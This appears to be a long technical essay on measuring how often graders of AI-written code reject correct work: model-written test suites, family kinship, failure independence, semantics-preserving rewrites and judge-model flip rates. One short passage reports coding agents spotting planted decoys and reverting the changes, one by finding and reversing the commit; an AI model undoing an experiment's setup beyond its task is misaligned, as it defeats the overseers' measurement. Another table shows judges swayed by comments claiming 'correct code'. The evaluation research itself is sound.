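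Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured false rejections using models from a single family. Claude models wrote short Python functions from a brief request, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tests. Sonnet's tests failed 33% of the correct functions when it saw only the request, and 0% when it also received a list of detailed rules. The 33% shows that solutions from the test author's own family can still expose a bad grader, though the 0% is weaker evidence that a grader is good. The researchers repeated the experiment with OpenAI and Google models, but they changed the models in every role at once, so the test author and the solver still came from the same family.

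Another reason for caution about the 0% is that a function counted as correct only if it passed a hidden test suite broader than the list of rules. The solvers never saw the rules, so a function that handled an unmentioned case differently counted as faulty and never entered the pool. The result mainly shows that Sonnet could turn explicit rules into accurate tests.

A pool of solutions that the grader has filtered is useless for measuring its false rejections. If a grader rejects 30 of 100 correct solutions and someone keeps only the 70 that pass, the measured rate is 0/70. A team can easily make this mistake by saving every model attempt that earned a reward during training, then using the saved programs as known-correct solutions to test a revised grader. The revision probably keeps most of the old checks, and every program that failed those checks is missing from the pool.

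The remaining problem is that a grader may be repaired using some solutions and then measured on the same ones. Setting some solutions aside beforehand solves this for human submissions, but it may not for model-written ones, because 50 new programs from a model that has already supplied 50 are likely to repeat many of them. Resampling can add little. In one of Chen and colleagues' word-list tasks, a model had to name every acceptable word, and the combined lists from ten attempts with random variation contained at most 55% of those words.

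### Model-written test suites on 1,560 correct programs

The fullest measurement of false rejections by model-written tests is the experiment by Chen and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which test suites written by four Qwen models accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. The experiment uses HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python exercises, each with a written description, a reference solution and an extended test suite, which determined whether a program was labeled correct. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, attempted the exercises repeatedly with some randomness in their output. They produced 2,464 programs, of which 1,560 passed the extended suite.

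Seven models then wrote one new test suite per exercise from the description alone, without reasoning first. A program passed a suite only if it passed every assertion without crashing or timing out after eight seconds. Suites from the Llama and Mistral families accepted 5% to 21% of the correct programs. The Qwen models had similar results (21% to 44%) on a second benchmark, MBPP+, which has 378 exercises.

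Most of the bad suites contained miscalculated outputs. In a separate run, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 164 suites, of which 115 ran properly but rejected the reference solution on an assertion, 15 crashed, and 34 accepted the solution. For an exercise on separating groups of parentheses, the model's suite required a `ValueError` for malformed input. The exercise description doesn't mention malformed input, and the reference solution raises no such error.

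The Qwen suites had errors this large even though they came from the same model family as the solvers. The 7-billion-parameter model had helped write the pool of solutions, yet its suites rejected 81% of the correct programs, more than those of any other Qwen model. When a model miscalculates an expected output, its suite rejects correct programs from every model, including its own. A shared family is more likely to distort the rejection rate once someone has removed the large errors.

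The prompt's wording also had an effect. Across four versions, the 14-billion-parameter model's suites accepted between 29% and 51% of the correct programs.

Newer models wrote somewhat better suites, but not consistently. Suites from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model accepted 32% of the correct programs, and those from the 32-billion-parameter model accepted 26%. In July 2026 the researchers tested two commercial models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1's suites accepted 36% and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted 44%. These two figures have the advantage that neither model is related to the models that wrote the pool.

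The researchers then allowed both commercial models a small amount of reasoning on a subset of 80 exercises. Opus's false-negative rate fell from 51% to 21%. GPT-5.1's rose from 61% to 68%, though the uncertainty is large enough that this may be no change. Reasoning had nearly closed the gap for both models on a simpler task, listing the words that satisfy a stated rule. That task only requires the model to apply the rule to each word, whereas writing a test suite requires it to work out from prose and a few examples what a correct program would return.

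### Discarding or repairing bad suites

Chen and colleagues tried two ways to make these suites usable. Both need at least one solution already known to be correct. The simpler one, a gate, applies the usual check by running each suite on the reference solution and discarding any suite that rejects it.

| Author of the suites | False-negative rate, all suites | Suites kept by the gate | False-negative rate, kept suites | Wrong programs caught by kept suites |
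|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.9% | 34.8% | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.4% | 20.1% | 5.1% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.1% | 26.8% | 2.5% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8% | 39.0% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.1% | 21.3% | 0.7% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.9% | 13.4% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

The gate takes little effort to run and is clearly worth using, but the low rates apply only to the exercises whose suites passed it. These are probably the easier ones, where a model is more likely to calculate every expected output correctly. Mistral's figure is based on only eight suites, two of which accepted every program they were given.

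Using more known-correct programs in the gate didn't help. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a gate with one program from the pool left a false-negative rate of 1.3%, and a gate with three left 2.4%. The difference is small and may be noise. All these programs also came from the same two Qwen models, and a second program that makes the same choices as the first can't expose much that the first missed.

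The other method, repair, keeps the inputs the model chose, runs the reference solution on them, and replaces each wrong expected output with what the reference returns. The repaired suite then has to pass the gate. The researchers deleted no assertions, since that would have let more suites through simply by making them test less. They measured the results on programs not used in the repair.

For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, repair raised the share of usable suites from 20.7% to 69.0%. The false-negative rate rose from 1.0% to 3.6%, but the suites still caught about 95% of wrong programs. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because they come from the separate run of 164 suites.) Weaker models gained more, with the number of usable suites rising by a factor of 4.7 for Llama-3.2-3B, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.6 for Mistral-7B. So the test inputs were mostly good,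 and the errors were in the expected outputs. All the Qwen suites that still failed after repair required an exception that the specification never mentions, which correcting an output value can't fix.

Repaired tests keep the reference solution's arbitrary choices in their expected outputs, which can be easy to miss in these exercises. For example, a repaired word-count test would still accept only "tea, milk, jam". Repair therefore suits tasks with a single correct output, and other tasks still need a checker.

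### The same suites on a second pool

The rates after gating and repair were all measured on programs written by Qwen models. Chen and colleagues therefore built a second pool from the same number of attempts by models from three other families, which they don't name. This pool contains 1,781 correct programs for 142 of the exercises. They again used the extended HumanEval+ suite to determine which programs were correct.

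| Suites | Rejected from the Qwen pool | Rejected from the pool by three other families | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, gated | 1.0% | 6.4% | 5.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B, repaired | 3.6% | 7.5% | 3.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, repaired | 3.5% | 12.3% | 8.8 points |
| Mistral-7B, repaired | 5.9% | 16.1% | 10.2 points |

Changing the pool raised the false-negative rate in every row, by a factor of between two and six.

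The rates rose more for the suites written by Llama and Mistral models, which aren't related to the Qwen pool, than for the repaired Qwen suites. If the main cause were that the Qwen suites had been lenient toward solutions from related models, the Qwen suites should have shown the largest rise.

Several other differences between the pools could account for it. The Qwen programs may be more like the reference solutions, which every suite in the table had to accept. The repaired suites also take their corrected outputs from the reference solutions. If a suite includes an input that the specification doesn't cover, a program has to treat that input as the reference does, whoever wrote the suite. The mix of exercises probably changed too. The same number of attempts produced 221 more correct programs, and some of these may be solutions to harder exercises, where the suites are worse. The comparison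 shows that the choice of pool matters a great deal, but not how much of the difference comes from the solutions and suites having related authors.

A crossed comparison could. It needs two model families, A and B, which each write graders and solutions for the same tasks, with the same number of correct solutions per task from each family. Write r(A, b) for the rate at which A's graders reject B's correct solutions, and so on. The effect of kinship is then

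k = ½ [r(A, b) + r(B, a) − r(A, a) − r(B, b)].

Suppose A's graders reject 2% of A's solutions and 9% of B's, while B's graders reject 6% of A's solutions and 5% of B's. The formula gives *k* = ½ (9 + 6 − 2 − 5) = 4 points, so kinship accounts for four of the seven points between the two rates for A's graders. The other three arise because B's solutions are more likely to be rejected in general. If strict graders and unusual solutions each add a fixed amount to the rejection rate, both effects cancel out of *k*.

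### Whether different authors are independent enough

Using several model families helps only if they make different choices. Researchers have long studied a closely related question in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. The vote protects against faults only to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs.

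Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two American universities in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Each student wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without discussing it with the others. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each program so that a common test wouldn't filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program.

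The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of the inputs. If program *i* fails on a share *pᵢ* of the inputs and the failures are independent, the chances that no program or exactly one program fails on a given input are

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The chance that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. At the observed failure rates, this gives about 126 shared failures in a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times the prediction and some 100 standard deviations above it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

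About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue at limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the study involved.

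Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200-test screening. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Pairs of imperfect programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs slightly less often (87 of 158 pairs, or 55%) than pairs from the same system (34 of 52, or 65%).

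Many of these shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, programs by several agents calculated the circle through all three. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can also contain them.

Both experiments also had false rejections. In the trial before Knight and Leveson's, some programs appeared to fail only because they did equivalent calculations in a different order and rounded differently. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every student the same function for comparing real numbers. Ron and colleagues found that, even with this function, the specification left open which of two angles to compare with a threshold. The two choices are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers in very close cases, and the trusted program used one of them. If the specification permits both, the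 experiment wrongly counted disagreements caused by the other choice as failures.

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), compared the tests that pairs of programs failed, using twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. If two programs fail *F₁* and *F₂* of *T* tests, they would share about *F₁F₂/T* failures by chance alone. Two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests would therefore share 1.2 failures on average, and sharing five would be about 4.3 standard deviations above that.

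Across all pairs, the average excess was 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on edge cases. Programs by different models overlapped less than programs by the same model, but only by 0.36 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 0.78 on edge cases. The choice of models made a larger difference. The least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average excess of 0.80, while some pairs of weaker models reached about 2.4.

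The researchers also asked for unconventional or creative solutions, but this had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed. Differences in the programs' text were also a poor guide to independence. C++ programs by different models scored 0.55 on a similarity scale, compared with 0.76 for programs by the same model, but much of the difference was in surface wording. When the researchers read 34 faulty solutions to one problem, they found 16 different patterns of failed tests, most of which came from the same mistaken idea.

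Models share errors outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, having the same developer raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more when both were wrong. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures on code, so we can't assume that better models' errors will be either more or less alike.

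In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If *m* forecasters have equally large errors with an average correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces the error as much as averaging *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For the three models, whose average correlation was 0.77, that is about 1.2 independent forecasters.

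This evidence is all indirect, because a solution pool contains only correct work. Two models may make the same mistakes in geometry but break ties differently, or make different mistakes but break ties the same way. Nogueira and colleagues also removed six problems because they allow several valid outputs, and those problems would have revealed how models choose among valid outputs. The results do suggest that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models have different habits, so it's better to examine the solutions themselves.

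### A sampling protocol

The following steps reduce the dependence between the grader and the pool, and make what remains easier to see.

1. **Exclude the grader author's family from the main estimate.** This includes models built from the author's weights or trained on its output. It also includes any model that repaired the grader or chose its test inputs. Solutions from the author's family are still useful as a separate group, since they make the crossed comparison possible.

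2. **Hide the grader and the reference solution.** Give each solver only the specification, in a new conversation, and remove anything from its working files that reveals the tests or the original answer. An agent with internet access may find a published solution, so turn access off unless the task requires it. The grader's author shouldn't see the solutions before writing the grader either.

3. **Collect ordinary solutions first, then ask for particular approaches.** A general request for creativity is unlikely to achieve much. Ask instead for a specific choice that the specification allows, such as "keep tied words in order of first appearance" or "return an empty list when k is 0, which the task leaves open". Someone other than the grader's author should list these choices. Keep the requested solutions separate, because they don't occur at their natural frequency.

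4. **Label every solution before running the grader.** The label source must be independent of the grader and its author. Save the labels, and don't remove a solution later merely because the grader rejected it. If a solution then turns out to be wrong, record the evidence from the specification that shows this.

5. **Look for tasks with no correct solutions.** These may be the tasks that every model misreads, including the one that wrote the grader. Report how many there are, and have a person solve at least some of them. Otherwise the estimate describes only the tasks that models find easy enough.

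6. **Measure diversity in more than the text.** Text similarity is useful for finding near-copies, but renaming variables changes the text without changing anything that a test could detect. Sort the programs by algorithm as well, and compare their outputs on inputs for which the specification allows several answers. In the word-count task, 60 programs might use five algorithms and still all break ties alphabetically. An input with ties would show this at once, while an input without them would make every correct program look the same.

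7. **Hold out a whole family.** Use solutions from some families to repair the grader, and leave one family unused until the grader is final. New samples from a family already used for repairs are a weaker test. If there are only three or four families, one can repeat the whole procedure with a different family held out each time, starting from the unrepaired grader.

8. **Report the rate for each family.** Give the number of tasks and correct solutions behind each rate, and compare families on the tasks that all of them solved. Suppose a grader rejects 4 of 400 correct solutions from one family and 6 of 50 from another. The combined rate is 10/450, or 2.2%, but the separate rates are 1% and 12%. If someone later uses the grader to train a model from the second family, about one in eight of its correct solutions may go unrewarded.

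## Rewriting a known-correct program

Each new solution in a pool must be shown to be correct. Rewriting a solution already known to be correct avoids most of that work, because a program that behaves identically on every input is also correct. A tester can take a correct program that the grader accepts, change its text in a way that can't affect its behaviour, and run the result through the same grader. If the grader rejects the rewrite, it has rejected correct work.

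### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of these rewrites that the grader rejects:

flip rate = P(reject rewrite | original accepted) = rejected rewrites of accepted programs ÷ all rewrites of accepted programs

Each rewrite is paired with its original, so it doesn't need its own label. Two programs that behave identically are either both correct or both wrong, so if the grader gives them different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong. The original's label is needed only to tell which one.

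The flip rate leaves out every correct program that the grader rejected in its original form, so it does not measure the false-negative rate. A grader that rejects the same 30% of correct programs however they are written has a false-negative rate of 30% and a flip rate of zero.

The flip rate also differs from the change in the overall pass rate, in which losses and gains cancel out. Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, had two models write formal checks for hardware designs before and after the designs were rewritten. When neutral names replaced the original ones, one model's accuracy on 295 cases rose from 53.9% to 63.7%. But it failed 19.5% of the cases it had previously got right, which implies 31 losses and 60 gains. These models wrote checks rather than grading work, but changes in a grader's verdicts can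 cancel out in the same way.

Judge models need one more control because they can give different verdicts on identical text. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which tests models that judge whether content is safe, found that GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on identical text 6.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 0.7%, both at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. Some rewrites can therefore fail even if the rewriting had no effect. Judging each accepted original a second time, unchanged, gives a baseline for these failures. If 14 of 200 accepted programs fail on the second run and 30 fail after rewriting, the flip rate is 15%, but rewriting accounts for only about 8 points of it.

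With a limited budget, it is better to judge many different rewrites once than a few rewrites repeatedly. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, derived this for coding agents, which they asked to fix bugs in rewritten codebases. If *R* runs cover rewrites of one program, with *K* runs for each rewrite, the variance of the estimated rate is

(*K*σ² + ν) / *R*,

where σ² is the variance between rewrites in the true probability of success and ν is the average variance of a single run. The total is smallest when *K* = 1. The same formula works for a judge's rejections.

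### Two catalogues of rewrites

This solution to the word-count task keeps tied words in order of first appearance:

```python
def top_k(words, k):
    counts = {}
    seen = []
    for w in words:
        if w in counts:
            counts[w] += 1
        else:
            counts[w] = 1
            seen.append(w)
    seen.sort(key=lambda w: -counts[w])
    return seen[:k]
```

The next version returns the same result for every list of words. It combines six common rewrites:

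```python
def rank(items, tally):              # extracted function
    return sorted(items, key=lambda w: -tally[w])

def top_k(words, k):
    order = []                       # renamed, and moved above
    tally = {}                       #   an independent statement
    unused = 0                       # unused code
    i = 0
    while i < len(words):            # "for" became "while"
        w = words[i]
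        if w not in tally:           # swapped branches
            tally[w] = 1
            order.append(w)
        else:
            tally[w] += 1
        i += 1
    return rank(order, tally)[:k]
```

Inlining, the reverse of extracting, replaces a function call with the function's body. Applying one rewrite at a time makes it easier to find the cause of each change in the grader's verdict.

In *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020), Rabin and Alipour used seven rewrites to test neural networks that predict the name of a Java method from its body. Renaming one variable from `other` to `var0` changed a prediction from `compareTo` to `getCount`. Mahmud and colleagues have fourteen rewrites for Python.

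| Kind of change | The seven for Java | The fourteen for Python |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Rename a variable | Rename a local variable |
| Order | Swap independent statements | Swap operands, as in `a + b`; turn `a < b` into `b > a` |
| Loops | Exchange `for` and `while` | Write out a `for` loop's iterator; unroll one pass of a `while` loop |
| Branches | Turn `switch` into `if`; reverse a true/false variable | Swap `if` and `else`; split `if a and b` into nested `if`s; add `not not` |
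| Added code | Add a try-catch block; add an unused string | Add a try-except block; add a condition that is always true; add an unreachable block, an unread string or an unused method |
| Text | None | Split a string into two joined pieces |

Neither catalogue includes extracting or inlining functions. Some of the Python additions are decoys. The unread string, for instance, can contain a phrase from the bug report, so an agent that searches the codebase for that phrase finds useless code.

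### Rewrites that change behaviour

Many rewrites are safe only under certain conditions. Rabin and Alipour include the try-catch block in their seven, although they note that it alters how a program handles errors. A Python version shows the problem:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)

def mean_wrapped(xs):
    try:
        return sum(xs) / len(xs)
    except Exception:
        return None
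```

For an empty list, `mean` raises an error and `mean_wrapped` returns `None`. If the specification requires an error, the grader is right to reject `mean_wrapped`. Mahmud and colleagues avoid this difference in behavior by re-raising the exception in the added block. They also skip any place where the program has redefined `Exception`.

Other rewrites fail in less obvious ways:

- **Reordering a floating-point sum.** In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, but `0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1` gives 0.6.
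- **Swapping the two sides of a plus sign.** This is safe for two numbers but not for two strings, which `+` joins in order. Mahmud and colleagues swap the operands only when a type-inference tool shows that both have suitable types.
- **Renaming something a caller uses.** If `k` becomes `n`, the call `top_k(words, k=3)` fails. Function names, parameters and imported names should therefore stay as they are.
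- **Changing how a loop reads its input.** The `while` version of `top_k` needs a list. The original also works on a stream of words that has no length.
- **Swapping a comparison in Java.** Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, list an exchange of the two strings in `a.equals(b)` among their 18 rewrites. If `b` is null, `a.equals(b)` returns false but `b.equals(a)` crashes.
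- **Adding a variable that nothing reads.** A Python function can call `locals()` to list its own variables, and the new one will appear in the list.

These conditions are much harder to check in a large codebase than in a short function. Mahmud and colleagues point out that names can come from other files, Python code often doesn't state its types, and a single variant may change thousands of places, so rare exceptions will turn up. They make a change only where they can establish from the code that it is safe.

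### Why output tests give a flip rate of zero

An ordinary test suite runs a program *P* on inputs *x₁* to *xₙ* and bases its verdict only on the outputs:

verdict(*P*) = *f*(*P*(*x₁*), …, *P*(*xₙ*)).

If *Q* is an exactly equivalent rewrite, then *Q*(*xᵢ*) = *P*(*xᵢ*) for every input, so *f* receives the same values and returns the same verdict. This is true for any *f*, even if every expected output in the suite is wrong.

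The word-count grader that accepts only "tea, milk, jam" shows what this means in practice. The original `top_k` returns that list, and so does every exact rewrite of it, so they all pass. Now change one line:

```python
    seen.sort(key=lambda w: (-counts[w], w))
```

The program now breaks ties alphabetically, as program B did, and the grader rejects it. Exact rewrites could not have produced this permitted variant from the original, because each one would have kept the output the same.

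Suppose a grader accepts one correct program and rejects another, and a tester makes 1,000 exact rewrites of each. The grader accepts every rewrite of the first program and rejects every rewrite of the second. The flip rate is 0/1,000, because it counts only rewrites whose original the grader accepted. The false-negative rate across all 2,000 rewrites is 50%.

A test suite that checks only outputs can still reject an equivalent rewrite. The rewrite may run more slowly or use more memory and so exceed a limit, or it may lack a public name that the tests import. The program or the tests may also involve randomness. If such a suite rejects a rewrite, the cause is probably one of these, or the rewrite wasn't equivalent. Running the suite is therefore an easy way to catch faults in the rewriting tool.

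A rewrite can also match the original on every valid input but differ on invalid ones. For k = −1, `top_k` returns all but the last word in its ranking, while a version built on Python's `Counter.most_common` returns an empty list. Both are correct, because the task doesn't allow that input. Strictly speaking, the second program is also a permitted variant, since it behaves differently from the original on that input.

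Exact rewrites are useful for testing graders whose verdict depends on the program's text or internal structure. Examples include a test that calls the helper function `rank` directly, which will fail if a rewrite inlines that function, and a grader that compares a patch with a stored one. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), a study of tools that revise code after a review, scores revisions partly by exact match with a human's version. It calls this a strict lower bound on success and adds two similarity scores because exact match is sensitive to small differences in syntax. Exact match would reject almost every rewrite if it were used as a pass-or-fail grader. Judge models are the most interesting case because they read the code but should ignore differences that don't matter.

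### Confirming that two programs are equivalent

No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, but several kinds of check are practical here because most of these rewrites are small and regular.

The strongest evidence that a rewrite preserves correct behaviour is a proof. One proof of a rewriting rule covers every place where the rule's conditions hold. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) did this for rewrites in LLVM, a compiler framework. A language model proposed proofs or counterexamples, and the proof checker Lean verified them. Of 148 rewrites, the system proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Compiler rewrites may resolve behaviour that the original left undefined, so the proofs show that the new program does only what the old one allowed.

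Renaming is simpler to check. Two programs are alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of their local variables, and a script can test this by comparing their structure. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) combined this test with checks that the renamed code still parses and compiles, and that each use of a name still refers to the same variable.

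Another approach is to run both programs on every input in a small domain. For `top_k`, the inputs could be all lists of one to six words drawn from a set of four, with every allowed value of k. That makes 17,472 cases, few enough to run quickly, and they include the pattern of ties in the tea-and-milk example. Aditi used the same approach for logical conditions with up to 16 true-or-false parts, or at most 65,536 combinations. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, also certified equivalent programs by exhaustive checks before showing them to judge models. They sensibly limit the claim to the domain they checked, since a difference could still appear on larger inputs.

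For bigger programs, one can compare the outputs of the original and the rewrite on many generated inputs, a method called differential fuzzing. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used it to check rewrites by six language models. The models had to make Python programs faster or simpler, and to return the code unchanged if they couldn't do so safely. The researchers ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 inputs for complete programs or 2,000 for single functions, and counted any difference in output as a failure.

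Of the 3,538 rewrites that compiled and finished in time, 933 changed the program's behaviour. The share ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. The existing tests missed 202 of the 933. If all the rewrites that preserved behaviour passed those tests, about 7% of the passing rewrites (202 of 2,807) had changed it. A tester who treated the passing rewrites as equivalent programs might measure a flip rate of up to 7% for a perfect judge. Having a conventional tool apply rewrites with known conditions is safer than asking a model to rewrite the code freely.

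Agreement on random inputs doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent. If they agree on 2,000 independent inputs, one can be 95% confident that they differ on less than about 0.15% of the inputs *that the generator produces*. For example, if the generator makes lists of six random words from a 100,000-word dictionary, probably none of the 2,000 lists will repeat a word, and the comparison won't detect a rewrite that fails to count repeats.

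Asking a language model is a poor way to check whether two programs are equivalent. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that models misread library functions and, in one case, misunderstood equivalence itself by treating success on an online judge's tests as sufficient evidence of it.

A project's own tests are a reasonable check that a rewrite preserves behavior, unless those tests are also the grader being measured. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their fourteen rewrites throughout three Python projects and ran the projects' test suites, which had nearly 43,000 tests in total. No test result changed. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the rewrites are equivalent, but it is useful evidence in a study of coding agents. The same check can't be used when measuring the flip rate of those test suites, because keeping only the rewrites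 that pass the tests removes every flip.

### Judge models' verdicts on equivalent code

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) measured something very close to the flip rate in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They took 236 Java and 96 Python functions that had passed a benchmark's tests and that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had judged correct. They rewrote each function by hand in one of six ways and asked both models to judge the new version.

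| Judge | Flip rate, Java | Flip rate, Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 21% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 46% | 54% |

When the researchers planted a bug in each function instead, both models rejected at least 88% of the faulty versions. They rejected a much smaller share of the equivalent versions, so they weren't simply rejecting everything the second time.

The experiment had no second run on the unchanged functions, so some of the changed verdicts may be random. GPT-4-turbo rejected 28% of all the Java functions that passed the tests and 54% of the Python ones. Among functions it had already accepted once, it rejected 21% and 36% after rewriting. Its first verdict thus predicted its second only weakly, either because the rewrites had a large effect or because the verdicts were unstable to begin with. The two languages are also hard to compare, because a quarter of the Java rewrites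 exchanged one loop form for another, compared with only 3% of the Python ones.

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with six judge models and five programming languages. For each language, they collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs that people had submitted to beginners' contests on AtCoder. They removed the comments, then changed each program in several ways that don't affect what it does. For commercial models, they averaged the results of three runs. The table shows their results for correct Python programs, converted to false-negative rates.

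| Judge | Original | Random variable names | Comment stating "correct code" | Comments describing the wrong task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 12.7% | 7.8% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.3% | 15.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.8% | 27.0% | 17.2% | 51.3% |

Replacing meaningful variable names with random letters made all three judges reject *fewer* correct programs, but they also accepted more incorrect ones, so their judgement hadn't improved. GPT-4o accepted 44.6% of incorrect Python programs, up from 36.9%. Adding a function that the program never calls raised GPT-4o's false-negative rate from 15.3% to 22.3%, but lowered Gemini's slightly, to 18.4%.

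These are net changes, so they give only a minimum for the flip rate. GPT-4o accepted 84.7% of the original programs and 7.0 points fewer after the unused function was added, so it must have rejected at least 8% of the programs it had previously accepted (7.0 ÷ 84.7). Where the net change is favourable, the minimum is zero, however many verdicts changed. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) reports a case where changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. On one benchmark, GPT-OSS had to decide whether pairs of programs do the same thing. Its overall score rose by only 0.31 points after rewriting, but 3.5% of its answers went from right to wrong and 4.0% went from wrong to right.

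Newer judges may well do better than the old ones in both studies, but they may still be sensitive to equivalent rewrites. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about how short programs execute fell from 99.24% to about 76.4% when the researchers renamed variables or made other equivalent changes. Accuracy changed much less for most of the other models. A judge that checks code by reading it also has to work out how the code executes, so the flip rate is worth measuring for each new judge.

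### Whether anyone would submit the rewrite

A high flip rate matters less if it comes from code that nobody would write. Le-Cong and colleagues asked ten developers to assess 1,098 rewrites of faulty Java methods, with five developers assessing each one. Developers judged a rewrite unnatural if it made the code less readable or broke its conventions. At least four of the five developers judged 58% of the rewrites natural and 19% unnatural, and they were more divided on the rest. Changes to whole statements had the highest share of unnatural rewrites, at more than 60%. For example, reversing an `if` and its `else` can nest a simple chain of conditions inside another block.

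The researchers then tested seven automatic repair tools on the rewritten methods. Natural rewrites caused 52.4% of the changes in the quality of the tools' repairs, and unnatural ones caused 24.6%. Each unnatural rewrite, however, was about 1.4 times as likely to cause a change as a natural one. Leaving out unnatural rewrites would therefore lower the measured sensitivity of these tools, but most of that sensitivity would remain. This may not be true of judge models.

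Strange code can also affect an experiment in unintended ways. Mahmud and colleagues found that when they planted too many decoys, agents often noticed and restored the original codebase. One agent found the commit that had added the changes in the version history and reversed it. A judge model or a human reviewer might similarly react to code that looks deliberately obscured.

Rewrites that programmers make routinely, such as choosing another sensible variable name or moving a few lines into a function, are best for measuring a flip rate that applies to ordinary submissions. Random names and unused functions are better kept for a separate stress test with its own flip rate. In both cases, the specification has to cover only behaviour. If it also requires readable code, a judge may be right to reject a program full of random variable names.

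## Testing other forms of the same answer

An exact rewrite of a program produces the same output, so it reveals little about tests that check only the output. Rewriting can reveal much more when the output is itself the submission, as in a mathematics question. The answer may be a number, a formula, a set, a phrase or a structured record, and most of these can be written in several equally correct forms. An answer checker stores one form as the reference answer and should accept the others.

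### Extract, normalise, compare

Most answer checkers work in three steps, and any of them can cause a false rejection. The checker first extracts the final answer from the response, usually by looking for the LaTeX typesetting command `\boxed{...}`. If the solver writes "The answer is 0.028672" instead, the checker may find nothing, or may treat the whole sentence as the answer. Rejecting this response is a false rejection only if the instructions didn't require a box. The prompt that Cai and colleagues used does require one, so an unboxed answer breaks the specification. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that extraction alone can shift a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

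The checker then normalises the answer, for example by deleting spaces or turning `\dfrac`, which prints a larger fraction, into `\frac`. Any harmless differences this step misses remain during the comparison. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested two configurations of Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker. Both accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop.

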